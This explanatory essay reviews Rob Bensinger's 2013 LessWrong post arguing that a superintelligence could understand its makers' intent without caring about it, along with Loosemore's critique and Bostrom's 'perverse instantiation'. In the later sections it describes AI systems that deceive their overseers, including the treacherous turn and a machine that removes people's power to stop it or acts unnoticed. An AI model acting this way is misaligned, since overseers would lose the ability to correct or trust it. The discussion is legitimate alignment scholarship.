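# "The genie knows, but doesn't care": the 2013 argument that an AI can understand its makers' intent without adopting it

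## The post, its author and the ideas it assumes

*The genie knows, but doesn't care* is an essay on AI safety that Rob Bensinger published in September 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He claims that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at reaching goals in nearly all domains, would understand what its makers meant by their instructions, but that this understanding would not lead it to do what they meant unless they had already built it to.

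The essay begins with a fable in which someone summons a superintelligence, cries "I wish for my values to be fulfilled!", and ends up gnashing their teeth in a heap of ashes. The wisher considers three explanations. The machine may have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to carry it out, but then it was not a superintelligence. It may have been malicious, but it would hate the wisher only if someone had deliberately built it to, and nobody had. Having ruled out all three, the wisher concludes that the disaster cannot have happened. By the same reasoning, making an AI safe only requires telling it to be safe, because a machine that doesn't understand the order is too stupid to hurt anyone, and one that understands it will comply.

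The wisher has overlooked the possibility of a machine that is clever, powerful and free of malice, but doesn't care what the wisher really meant. Bensinger thinks this possibility is easy to miss because the dangerous genies of fiction are tricksters or bunglers. A real wish-granting machine, if it followed spoken commands at all, would do so in whatever way best fit its own values. He concludes that programmers have to make an AI care about safety at the outset, before it becomes too fast or complicated to control, and that to do this they must know how to write safety into code themselves.

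### Bensinger and the thread

LessWrong dates the post to 06:42 UTC on 6 September 2013. At least one comment is dated the previous afternoon, so some version of the post was probably up by 5 September.

Bensinger, who then posted as RobbBB, was defending the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the safety of advanced AI. It is unclear whether he already worked there. A commenter on his side described the post as "an article by somebody unaffiliated with MIRI supporting MIRI's case". His MIRI staff page, *Rob Bensinger*, lists 2013 as the year he joined but gives no month, so if the commenter was right, he joined within four months of the post. He later became MIRI's Outreach Coordinator. On his LessWrong profile, he gives his job as communications at MIRI and notes that his posts reflect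 his own views unless he indicates otherwise.

The post drew 496 comments, a few of them as late as May 2023. Bensinger was answering critics, chiefly Richard Loosemore, whose 2012 article had attacked the idea of a "dumb superintelligence". The discussion was heated. One participant told the forum's regulars that the rest of the world saw them as a quasi-cult. Yudkowsky dismissed Loosemore and another critic, Alexander Kruel, as "semitrolls", and called Bensinger's work "highly valuable". Bensinger wrote that he had raised the matter because disputes over first principles forced him to turn premises he had not thought about at much length into arguments. He did not regard the exchange as typical of serious discussion of the subject.

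### The vocabulary

Bensinger's argument depends on the distinction between a seed AI and the superintelligence it becomes. A seed AI is the first, less capable program, which humans write and which then improves itself. It becomes a superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, repeated self-improvement that takes an AI from modest to superhuman ability. Commenters in the thread call this "FOOM". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) framed the open question about such an explosion as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

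A utility function is the rule by which an agent ranks outcomes and so chooses actions. In the standard mathematical treatment, the agent works out an expected utility for each action *a* it could take,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and it takes the action with the highest total. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *o* if it does *a*. U(*o*) is how highly it ranks that outcome. What the agent knows about the world goes into P, and what it is after goes into U. For the stock example of this literature, a machine that maximizes paperclips, U(*o*) is just the number of paperclips in *o*. Bensinger and MIRI write as though an advanced AI would have something like a utility function, an assumption that some of their critics reject.

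A terminal goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps reach another goal. The paperclip machine's terminal goal is to make more paperclips, and getting steel is an instrumental goal. The programmers' intent is what they wanted from the AI, which may differ from both the objectives they wrote down and what their code makes the machine pursue.

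Friendliness, with a capital F, means having goals that reliably produce outcomes good by human values. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for an AI whose design makes it benevolent. The standard is much higher than the kindness or cooperative manner that the ordinary word suggests. Bensinger writes that most humans would turn out unintentionally Unfriendly if given unlimited power. He also pointed out in the thread that "Friendly AI" can mean either a Friendly superintelligence or a Friendly seed, which will reliably produce one.

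### The five theses

Bensinger takes several premises as given and refers readers elsewhere for them. They come from MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which the institute had published that May. The theses are:

1. Intelligence explosion: a sufficiently smart AI can quickly make large gains in ability and reinvest them, for instance by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time, and it will reach a very high level before such gains run out.
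2. Orthogonality: almost any set of preferences can belong to a mind of great intelligence, including a preference for nothing but paperclips.
3. Convergent instrumental goals: most final goals give rise to some of the same intermediate ones, since a galaxy of happy beings and a galaxy of paperclips both require matter and energy.
4. Complexity of value: even an idealized account of human preferences is long, in the technical sense that no short computer program could generate it.
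5. Fragility of value: a goal system that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value, because the loss of a single dimension can remove almost all of it.

MIRI illustrates the last of these with a telephone number. Dialing nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted. Another illustration is an alien species with nearly all of human value but much less capacity for boredom. It might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience over and over with slight variations.

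Orthogonality allows Bensinger's genie to be both brilliant and indifferent. He relies on complexity and fragility when he treats a nearly correct description of human values as no safer than a bad one. The third thesis underlies his remark that intelligence helps with nearly every goal while Friendliness helps with barely any. None of these ideas was generally accepted in 2013. Yudkowsky wrote in the thread that he did not think anyone could ever convince the field of AI or philosophy even of orthogonality, which he considered basic.

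MIRI derives two lemmas from the five theses. One concerns indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values. The AI might model how humans make decisions, then idealize the result by working out what people would want if they knew everything it knew. MIRI holds that a direct list leads to a bad outcome however pleasant its items sound. For example, an AI with the final goal "make people happy" would turn everyone's pleasure centers up to maximum.

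The other lemma is that a Friendly AI is possible but takes considerable extra work. Its goals have to survive something like a billion self-modifications, whereas an intelligence explosion might begin with a cruder program, such as one that rewrites itself by genetic algorithms (random variation and selection) without preserving any fixed preferences. A careful project would then have a harder job than a careless one, so MIRI concluded that research should start early and that a Friendly AI project would need some advantage over its rivals. MIRI was less worried about villains than about the fact that nobody, well-meaning or not, knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known and stable preferences.

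### Three earlier essays

Yudkowsky and others had already made Bensinger's central point, and Bensinger presents the post as a follow-up to three of Yudkowsky's essays from 2007 and 2008. Those three are part of the Sequences, a series of several hundred essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009 for the blogs LessWrong and Overcoming Bias.

The Outcome Pump, the machine in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), has no mind. It is an imaginary device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads on a coin toss brings a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, the odds shift from 1:1 to 99:1 in favor of tails. In Yudkowsky's example, the owner uses a wheelchair and his elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump cannot take instructions in English,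 so he holds up her photograph for its scanners and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. The device has a regret button that makes a reset almost certain in any future where the owner presses it, but a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it.

The owner could add a rule against explosions, but then his mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Each new rule excludes one disaster he has thought of, and the wish grows toward a list of his judgments on every possible course of events. He wanted her alive, unhurt and not traumatized, and he would have reluctantly accepted the death of the family dog to save her. A human rescuer needs no such instructions, because it would never occur to them to blow up the building.

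Yudkowsky compares this blind spot with a mistake by biologists who expected that selection for small populations would produce animals that restrained their own breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection, the result was cannibalism, a solution too ugly for the biologists to have thought of. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that shared all of the wisher's criteria would be safe, and would hardly need the wish. In May 2024 he added a preface stressing that the essay is about how much a machine's goals would have to include, not what the machine could predict.

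Yudkowsky's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) is about the picture people have in mind when they imagine programming an AI. They think of a small ghost inside the computer who reads the instructions and decides whether to go along with them. He borrows stories from programming tutors to show how natural the picture is. One student put explanatory comments in his code because he could not see how else the computer would understand what he wanted. Another's program printed the total cost of some apples and carrots before the lines that calculated it, and so always printed zero; he thought the computer should put the steps in the right order, since the right order was obvious. (A reader objected that some programming languages do exactly that. They do, because their designers built it in.)

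Yudkowsky answers, "The program is the AI." There is nothing separate from the code that could notice what the programmer must have meant. He accepts that a machine can do things its makers did not foresee. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, found better moves than its programmers could have, but every move resulted from a chain of causes that began with their code. He applies the same reasoning to the common worry that a self-modifying AI would remove the constraints its makers imposed. The decision to remove them would also have to come from the original program, and a Friendly AI as he conceives it has no selfish core for a conscience to restrain.

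The remaining essay, Yudkowsky's *Truly Part Of You* (2007), is about knowledge. It starts from a complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about AI programs that stored facts such as "happiness is a state of mind" as links between labeled nodes. The HAPPINESS node was empty, and only the English word made it look like knowledge. McDermott suggested replacing such labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "state of mind" became G1073, and seeing whether the programmer still admired the system. Yudkowsky turns this into a test for people as well, asking whether you could work out a piece of knowledge again if someone deleted it from your mind. If a program merely stores "seven plus six equals thirteen" and the fact is deleted, a human has to type it back in, whereas a program that can add can work it out again. By that test, a programmer who types the word "Friendly" into a seed AI has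 given it a label, and the machine cannot work out what the label covers unless the programmer also gives it a way to do so.

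## The charge of "dumb superintelligence" and the post's reply

The wisher in Bensinger's fable reasons that a machine too stupid to understand an order is also too stupid to hurt anyone. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher affiliated with Wells College in New York State, had made a similar argument in *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, a 2012 article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. Bensinger quotes a passage from it and replies at length, though Loosemore complained in the thread that he had been misread.

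### Loosemore's argument

The example they argued over comes from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He imagined an all-powerful computer instructed to maximize human pleasure, and suggested that it might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. People at MIRI told similar stories. In a longer essay that the IEET published in 2014, Loosemore quotes one by Luke Muehlhauser from MIRI's FAQ, in which a superintelligence with the goal of maximizing happiness might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia that suits their current brains.

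Loosemore objects that the difference between maximizing pleasure and drugging everyone is one of many subtle things a mind has to grasp, and a machine that missed it would miss others. It might not realize that a million amps would fry its own circuits, or know which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. On this view, dumb AIs "are not an existential threat."

This objection is harder to dismiss than it looks, for two reasons. First, the machine can't plausibly be confused about pleasure alone. To put all of humanity on a drip against its will, it has to predict how people will resist and outmaneuver them, which requires understanding that they object, the very thing it supposedly doesn't understand. Second, Loosemore is talking about an AI that has been confused in this way throughout its development, and he says such an AI "would never have become powerful in the first place." Anyone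 who defends the scenario by supposing that the machine is brilliant about everything else has to explain how such a large error stayed confined to one subject as the machine developed.

So the defender seems to face a dilemma. A machine that doesn't understand what people mean by pleasure is incompetent and therefore harmless, while one that does understand has no reason to put people on the drip.

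The researcher Bill Hibbard had made a similar argument before Loosemore, in 2006. Yudkowsky had criticized a proposal of Hibbard's by asking what would happen if an AI took its goals from a neural network trained to recognize smiling faces. The AI might work well during development and then, once it was powerful enough, fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. Loosemore thought this objection was exactly right. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the computer scientist Alan Bundy (2016) reached a related conclusion by a different route, arguing that the danger from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that such machines threaten individual people but not humanity.

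Part of the disagreement is over the word "intelligence". Loosemore points out that if a person proposed to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains, others would take it as a sign of insanity, yet Muehlhauser attributes the same plan to a superintelligence. Bensinger and MIRI use the word to mean skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are, so a monstrous goal doesn't count against a machine's intelligence. One could object that Loosemore has simply redefined "superintelligence" to exclude any machine that would do such a thing. Loosemore anticipated this objection and answered that it fails if there are substantive grounds for separating the two kinds of machine. That seems fair, but the ground he offers in the 2012 passage is that the drip shows a general confusion about the world, and Bensinger rejects that inference.

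### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger agrees that a superintelligence would understand the wish. He thinks it should understand the wisher's meaning better than the wisher does. What he denies is that the drip is evidence of a misunderstanding. His reply comes down to this:

1. What an AI does depends both on what it believes about the world and on what its utility function ranks highly.
2. An AI can therefore do something its makers abhor because it believes something false, or because it believes only true things and its utility function gives no weight to what they want.
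3. Superintelligence makes false beliefs of the relevant kind unlikely. It places no constraint on what the utility function ranks highly.
4. Loosemore infers from the AI's behavior that it must be ignorant, and this inference is sound only if ignorance is the sole possible cause.

Therefore an AI that would put everyone on a drip is not necessarily ignorant, and it may be intelligent enough to do it.

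The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Bensinger writes that "superintelligence only implies that the genie's map can compass your true values." The map is the machine's picture of the world, and a good enough one will include human wishes because they are facts about the world. He adds that superintelligence does not imply that the machine's terminal values are "pinned" to the wisher's. Pinning them would require building the utility function to rank highest whatever the map shows the wisher to want, which improving the map doesn't do.

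Yudkowsky had used a chess analogy for the same purpose. A player can see at a glance which pieces stand on white squares and which on black, but the difference matters to the player only when it affects the chance of winning, as it does for a bishop, which can never leave the color it starts on.

Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard also anticipates Bensinger's reply. In *Magical Categories*, he pointed out that telling two photographs apart is trivial, since a computer need only compare the pixels. But a network trained to sort new photographs into smiles and non-smiles may draw the boundary somewhere its trainers never intended, in a region that none of their examples covered. An AI could then recognize that a molecular smiley is not a person's face, while the network that supplies its goals counts both as smiles. Yudkowsky added that excluding the tiny faces wouldn't help much, because the AI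 would then produce as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

This also addresses Loosemore's point about the machine's history. If the machine was never confused, confusion couldn't have held it back as it grew more capable. One commenter on the post illustrated this with a robot that has to fetch a banana as fast as possible while a few people guard it. A robot with few resources talks the guards into handing it over, or buys it if it has money. A cleverer one finds a route that keeps it out of their sight. If its makers give it a plasma cannon, it shoots the guards and picks up the banana. The robot is polite at first only because that is the quickest method it has. Its goal is the same in each case, and it never misunderstands anything.

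The example shows how a machine could get through its early development without a blunder its makers would notice, but not that this is likely. Makers who watched the robot closely might learn a good deal about its priorities long before they gave it a cannon.

### An illustration with two plans

An example with invented numbers shows how a machine can know exactly what people want without that knowledge affecting its choice. Suppose programmers have written a utility function that measures only pleasure, and the machine is choosing between two plans. Plan A, the dopamine drip, scores 100 on pleasure, and the machine forecasts a 1% chance that people will approve of it. Plan B, a program of medicine, leisure and good company, scores 60, with a 99% chance of approval.

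The machine chooses A because 100 is more than 60. It might start with no idea what people would think and put the chance of approval at 50% for each plan. After reading their books and talking to them, it might arrive at 1% and 99%, and later scan their brains and become certain. It chooses A at every stage, however accurate its forecast, because the forecast is not one of the numbers it compares.

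Suppose instead that the programmers had included approval in the score:

score = pleasure + *w* × (chance of approval),

where *w* is the weight they give to it. Plan A now scores 100 + 0.01*w* and plan B scores 60 + 0.99*w*, so B wins if 0.98*w* is greater than 40, which means a weight above about 40.8. A machine with a weight of 10 cares about approval a little and still chooses the drip.

With a weight of 50, the machine's knowledge starts to affect its choice. With its earlier estimate of a 50% chance of approval for both plans, it would have scored A at 125 and B at 85, and chosen A. With the better forecast, it scores A at 100.5 and B at 109.5, and chooses B. In this version, Loosemore is right that a more intelligent machine is safer, but only because the programmers gave approval enough weight.

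Even a machine that scores only pleasure may have a use for the forecast. Suppose it is still weak enough for people to stop any plan they disapprove of, and a stopped plan produces no pleasure. Plan A then has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and plan B has 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, so the machine chooses B.

| What the machine scores | Plan A (drip) | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure only | 100 | 60 | A |
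| Pleasure, plus approval with a weight of 10 | 100.1 | 69.9 | A |
| Pleasure, plus approval with a weight of 50 | 100.5 | 109.5 | B |
| Pleasure only, while people can stop a plan they dislike | 1 | 59.4 | B |

The last two machines make the same choice for different reasons. In the expected-utility formula, the third-row machine has approval in U, the ranking of outcomes. The bottom-row machine has it only in P, the forecast of what will happen, because disapproval is an obstacle to producing pleasure. If people lose the power to interfere, the third-row machine continues with plan B, while the bottom-row machine switches to plan A, the drip. The bottom-row machine might also try to end people's power to interfere sooner, or carry out plan A without anyone noticing, and its excellent understanding of what people want would help it do both.

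### Whether the drip is a mistake

One commenter in the thread argued that the machine that chooses the drip has made no factual error, because the drugged humans would indeed be happy. Bensinger likewise distinguished a machine that believes something false from one that does something we dislike. Only false belief is a failure of intelligence in his sense. The machine could pass any exam on human psychology, including a question about whether people want to be on a drip, and still manufacture the drug.

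How convincing this is depends on what the programmers' code refers to. Marcus wrote about "pleasure", which a drug could fairly plausibly supply. In the thread, Loosemore preferred "make humans happy" and argued that this phrase implies that humans get some say in the matter. He is surely right about what English speakers mean, since someone who asks a friend to make their grandmother happy hasn't authorized the friend to sedate her.

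But the meaning of the phrase determines what the machine should do only if the phrase is its goal. The utility function could contain at least two different things. One is a measurement, such as the activity of certain brain cells, that the programmers chose because they thought it correlated with happiness. The machine would then be right to believe that the drip will produce a very high reading, whatever "happy" ordinarily means. The other is a reference to the human concept itself, so that the machine's goal is for people to be happy in whatever sense the speakers had in mind. For that machine, choosing the drip would be a factual error, and a superintelligence would not make it.

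Loosemore's argument works against the second machine, and Bensinger's reply is about the first, so we can't say that either has refuted the other until we know which machine the programmers have built. Critics of the scenario have some reason to be annoyed, because the people who tell it often state the goal in plain English and then describe what a machine would do with a much cruder one. But as Yudkowsky had already argued in his essays on wishes and on ghosts in the machine, stating a goal in English doesn't put it into a utility function. Somebody has to write the code that makes the machine's goal depend on the intended concept, and Loosemore doesn't explain how in his 2012 passage.

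The first machine isn't disobeying anyone either, though the post's title can suggest a servant who understands an order and ignores it. A later commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Bensinger is warning of a machine that cares too much about its utility function and maximizes it exactly. The machine doesn't care what its makers intended when they wrote the function, because they never made that intent part of it.

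### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom gave the same answer in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which an AI achieves its goal in a way that its programmers did not foresee and would hate. His examples resemble Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump. In one, an AI told to make people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers rule out direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. For the goal of making people happy, Bostrom gives much the same example as MIRI, involving implanted electrodes.

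Bostrom then imagines a reader protesting that a superintelligence must know this isn't what anyone meant. He grants that it may well know. But the programmers gave it the goal of making people happy, and following their intentions is no part of that goal, so "the AI will care about what we meant only instrumentally." *Superintelligence 12*, a post written for a reading group on the book, shortens this to a question and answer in which the AI knows what we meant, but its goal is to make us smile.

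The word "instrumentally" adds a point that is easy to miss in Bensinger's title. Bostrom's AI does care what its programmers meant, but only because this helps it reach its own goal, as a burglar cares when the owners will be home. It may work to find out what they meant so that it can pretend to share their intentions until it is too strong for them to switch it off or change its goal. Bostrom calls the moment it stops pretending a "treacherous turn". This AI is like the machine in the bottom row of the table, except that it also deceives its programmers.

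A commentary that the IEET published on the book accepts the logic but expresses unease about where it leads. It notes that other writers on AI risk call the difficulty the "literalness problem", and that Loosemore has criticized them for assuming a particular style of AI system that developers need not adopt. It also warns that relying on the treacherous turn has "significant epistemic costs". The table shows what one of these might be. While people can still interfere, a machine that values their approval and one that merely needs it behave identically, so its makers learn very little from seeing either choose plan B. Someone who believes in the treacherous turn can therefore dismiss almost any amount of good behavior. The belief may still be true, but it is hard to test by observing the machine.

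### What the reply proves

"The genie knows, but doesn't care" can mean several things, and the argument so far supports them to very different degrees.

The weakest claim is that knowledge does not entail caring. A machine could, without contradiction, know exactly what its makers want and give it no weight. Bensinger proves this, provided we accept his picture of an AI whose beliefs are separate from its utility function. The pleasure-scoring machine above is one example, and one is enough to show that such a machine is possible. It is also enough to answer Loosemore's 2012 inference from the machine's bad behavior to its stupidity. Someone who thinks that goals and knowledge would be too entangled to separate in any generally intelligent mind can still reject Bensinger's picture, and the proof with it. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore went further and called the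 whole class of scenarios logically incoherent.

Bensinger also makes a stronger claim, that knowledge will not cause an AI to care. If its decision criteria contain no seed of Friendliness to begin with, he writes, "no argument or discovery will spontaneously change its heart." This goes beyond saying that knowing and caring are logically independent, since one could still regularly cause the other. People who get to know their neighbors often come to care about them, and one might hope that studying humanity in enough detail would change a machine too.

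The example with two plans can't establish that, because it assumes a fixed utility function. Bensinger also needs the premise that only the machine itself, acting on the goals it already has, changes its goals. That is reasonable for the case he had in mind, a finished program that rewrites its own code, and his argument about the seed AI is meant to support it. It is less obviously true when a single training process shapes both the machine's knowledge and its goals, since the two might then develop together.

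Some philosophers would object that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. On their view, an AI that learned the moral truth would be somewhat motivated to act on it. David Hume held that reason does not supply our ultimate ends, and the orthogonality thesis is a similar but narrower claim about intelligence and final goals. But Bensinger doesn't have to settle that dispute to answer Loosemore, because the machine's knowledge that humans would hate the drip is knowledge of human psychology. A philosopher could think that moral knowledge always motivates and still accept that one can know what other people want without being moved by it, as torturers presumably do.

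The strongest claim is the one in the title, that the genie will not care. This is a prediction, and an argument about what is possible can't establish it. The orthogonality thesis doesn't help much either, since it doesn't specify how often each combination of goals and intelligence will occur. A commenter on LessWrong complained years later that "doesn't" should have been "might not", which is right if the title is meant as a general statement about superintelligent machines.

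To get from "might not" to "doesn't", Bensinger has to claim that the people who build the machine will give it a goal that omits what they want or gets it slightly wrong, and that they will fail to correct this in time. He gives two reasons to expect this, besides the usefulness of intelligence and the fragility of value. Far more researchers were working on making AI capable than on making it Friendly, and a clumsy first attempt at a capable AI can be improved step by step. These claims about research priorities and technical difficulty could be false even if everything he says about knowing and caring is true. The most direct refutation would be a workable method of making the machine's goal depend on what its programmers meant.

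## Why not simply program the AI to do what we mean?

An obvious approach is to make "do what we mean" the machine's goal. Bensinger quotes a critic who argued that if the AI knows its makers want paperclips without anyone getting killed, they can program it to make paperclips in the way they mean. A superintelligence will be able to work out what they mean, so the machine would seem to do the hard part.

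Bensinger calls this route A and compares it with two others:

- Route A: solve the problem of meaning in general and build an AI that follows the real meaning of instructions. Then tell it "Satisfy my preferences" and wait for it to become smart enough to work out what they are.
- Route B: solve the problem of preference in general, and program the AI directly to find out what humans prefer and to satisfy those preferences.
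- Route C: solve the problem of human preference in particular, and write our preferences into the code ourselves.

Suppose the AI only has to cook dinner for a family. On route C, the programmers write down that the father hates olives and the daughter can't eat nuts. On route B, they write a program that can work out what anyone would like to eat. On route A, they write a program that understands sentences, then tell it, "Cook us something we'd enjoy." Route A is appealing because the programmers don't need a theory of taste.

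In the thread, Bensinger called route C direct normativity, route B indirect normativity and route A "indirect indirect normativity". He could see why someone might prefer A to C, but not why they would prefer A to B. Yudkowsky had considered a similar shortcut in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the wish "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". He wrote that some genies could safely be given that wish, but that the Outcome Pump is a kind of genie for which no wish is safe.

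### Six problems with route A

The first problem Bensinger raises is that someone has to code the instruction to understand instructions. A seed AI may be too simple to grasp "Start understanding the true meaning of my sentences", in which case saying it achieves nothing. This argument is sound, but it shows only that route A takes work, as routes B and C also do.

The second problem is that interpreting meaning may be ten thousand different problems rather than one. Brains may encode different kinds of content so differently that no single algorithm could take any brain state and output what it means. For example, a program that matched words to visible objects might handle "The kettle is hot", but it would find no object to match to "seven" in "Seven is prime", and "I promise to pay you back" creates an obligation more than it describes anything. Bensinger raises this only as a possibility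 and gives no evidence that meaning is this fragmented. Even if it is, a single learning method might still be able to learn every kind of meaning.

Third, solving the problem of meaning may require solving the problem of preference. Suppose someone tells a robot to tidy a desk. "Tidy" means arranged as a person would find convenient, not packed into the smallest possible volume, and a robot that doesn't know what people find convenient may throw out a half-finished letter. If enough of language is like this, programmers on route A have to do all the work of route B and more. Bensinger thinks that, on the face of it, getting an AI to fully understand "Be Friendly!" is at least as difficult as programming Friendliness into it, with an added layer of indirection. The reasoning is good if language is like this, but he says only that it may be. It also partly supports Loosemore, since an AI that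 had mastered such a language would necessarily know a great deal about what people want.

The fourth problem is the most speculative. Even if meaning and preference are separate problems, meaning may be the harder one, because language could be messier than values, vary more between people, or depend more on culture. For example, an American who calls a meal "quite good" is usually praising it, whereas a British speaker may mean that it was merely adequate, even though both would hate to be burned by the soup. Bensinger claims only that this is "not inconceivable", and it is just as easy to find cases that point the other way. People agree much more about what "stealing" means, for instance, than about when it is wrong.

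Fifth, the meanings of sentences don't reduce to neat definitions. For most of history, a person whose heart and breathing had stopped for good counted as dead. Then ventilators began to keep some patients breathing after their brains had permanently stopped working. The old concept didn't settle whether these patients were dead, so doctors had to decide. An AI told to keep everyone alive might face much stranger cases, such as a frozen brain or a scanned copy of one. Bensinger says we shouldn't expect concepts to be consistent on reflection, stable over time or obvious to introspection. This is a good argument against trying to write the definitions down, but a weaker one against a machine that learns concepts from examples, as people do. Such a machine may still extend concepts in ways its teachers never intended, as Yudkowsky's smile detector does.

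The sixth problem matters most because it remains even if the AI understands every word. Bensinger points out that the "do" in "do what you're told" leaves "a lot of dangerous wiggle room". A good response to a request depends on goals the speaker hasn't mentioned, and an AI that doesn't already understand and care about human values may misjudge those goals or give them the wrong weight.

Yudkowsky gives a simple example of how a request can differ from what the speaker wants. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked and left him without a diamond. Yudkowsky says that Fred wants box B in the sense of "volition". But a helper who always followed volition over requests could overrule Fred whenever it thought it knew better. How much Fred would mind that depends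 on his values, and the helper can't learn this from the words "Give me box A".

This argument has some merit, though Bensinger's comparison seems too favorable to routes B and C. He says that stable preferences built by either one would clearly produce a Friendly AI, while it is not clear that route A would. But "satisfy" is as open to interpretation as "do". An AI programmed to satisfy human preferences might change people until they preferred whatever they already had. Route B avoids this only if we define success as satisfying preferences in the right way, and we could define success on route A just as generously.

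So the first, fifth and sixth problems are arguments, while the others depend on possibilities that Bensinger doesn't try to establish. That may be enough for his purpose. He doesn't claim that route B is the best approach, only that skill with language is not clearly the right target and is neither easy nor solved. (He also lists a seventh problem, that nobody can ask a superintelligence what code to build it from.)

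### Whether caring about intentions is the easier job

Bensinger concedes that some code might make an AI care perfectly about its programmers' true intentions, but says that finding that code would just mean we had solved Friendliness. A commenter replied that it is still far easier to program an AI to care about those intentions than to program in the intentions themselves, so this approach "helps a lot".

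The commenter has a point, because an instruction that refers to human values could be much shorter than a description of them, just as "whatever is in the safe" is a short phrase no matter how much the safe contains. We can't infer how hard a solution is to find from the fact that it would deserve the name "Friendliness". The complexity of value is a reason to avoid route C, but it doesn't imply that every way of referring to human values is complex. MIRI itself favored indirect normativity for much the same reason.

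In *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant was optimistic about something close to route B. In this view, what humans believe about right and wrong is a question for psychology, how their brains represent those beliefs is one for neuroscience, how an AI could learn these things is one for AI research, and checking the result is a matter of software testing. On one reading of the plan, the programmers wouldn't have to supply the neuroscience, because they would build an AI that was provably a good scientist and it would find out the rest. This is a reasonable way to divide up the learning, but it doesn't explain why an AI that had learned a theory of human morality would act on it.

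Another commenter in Bensinger's thread preferred plain English because they expected its failures to be less severe. A formal specification with one mistake might fail completely, like a logic program that can prove any falsehood once it contains a single false statement. An AI given orders in English would at worst produce something closer to "With Folded Hands", a science fiction story in which robots protect people so thoroughly that the people have nothing left to do. Bensinger answered that the machine works in mathematics either way. If the programmers speak to it in English, it still ends up with a formal goal, but the AI constructs that goal from their words instead of the programmers writing it themselves.

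Writing the goal in English doesn't leave any more room for error. An AI that treats its reading of the words as a guess might leave more, but somebody would have to design it to do that.

### "Then solve semantics in a seed"

One participant in the thread argued that route A adds no work, because an AI must be able to handle natural language to count as a general AI, let alone a superintelligent one. Somebody would therefore have to solve the problem of meaning whichever route the programmers took.

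Bensinger disputed the premise that a generally intelligent AI must master human language. Aliens about as intelligent as we are probably couldn't pass for humans in conversation, nor could we pass for them, yet both species would be generally intelligent. This is true but a weak objection, because an AI that humans build and want to use would have good reason to learn their language. His better answer was that the AI needs to be safe before it becomes superintelligent. A superintelligence will be able to work out what we mean, so programmers can leave most of the work of understanding English to it if they have already made it safe. If they haven't, it is late to start.

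The commenter replied, "Then solve semantics in a seed." Yudkowsky asked him to continue on Bensinger's blog, and Bensinger didn't answer the point in the thread.

The suggestion deserved an answer, because if programmers can build a seed AI that understands language well while it is still too weak to do much harm, the objection about timing largely disappears. In 2013 nobody knew how to build such an AI, so Bensinger could fairly regard the suggestion as replacing one unsolved problem with another. Language models have since made it look much less far-fetched.

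Bensinger also objected that even when the AI arrives at the right understanding, "that understanding won't be linked to its utility function" unless the programmers have coded the link. A solution in the seed would not by itself remove this objection. Like the machine that scored only pleasure, a seed AI could understand "make us happy" perfectly and still rank outcomes exactly as before. The programmers have to write code that ranks outcomes using the AI's understanding of sentences, and decide whose sentences count, as of when, and what to do if two of them conflict.

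*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, a later essay on AIs that learn somewhat as brains do, gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine could make the connection for itself. In its example, the thought of the moon has a positive valence for someone, which roughly means that the thought is attractive when that person is deciding what to do. A smart person would realize that this makes no sense. But people decide by thinking of something and noticing its valence, so the realization has to affect a valence somewhere before it can affect what they do. The same would be true of an AI that discovered its goal was not what its makers meant.

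The commenter said he had never suggested that the link would exist without code. He claimed that programming an AI to follow plain English instructions isn't obviously harder, or more fragile, than programming it to follow a formal statement of what those instructions mean. He also suggested combining the two. The programmers would give the AI a detailed account of "happy" along with the English sentence that the account is supposed to capture. The sentence would take priority, so the AI would reject the account if it judged the account to be wrong.

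Bensinger's demand for a link doesn't refute this proposal, because it describes one. Whether it would work depends on how the programmers get the machine to treat the sentence as the authority and on what the machine counts as capturing it.

### The user who became easier to understand

A commenter gave an example of how the link could go wrong. Someone programs an AI to prefer states of the world in which it understands what its user means. Its secondary goal, after some time to learn, is to maximize the user's happiness as it interprets the word. As soon as it is switched on, the AI pursues its first goal by rebuilding the user to be easier to understand.

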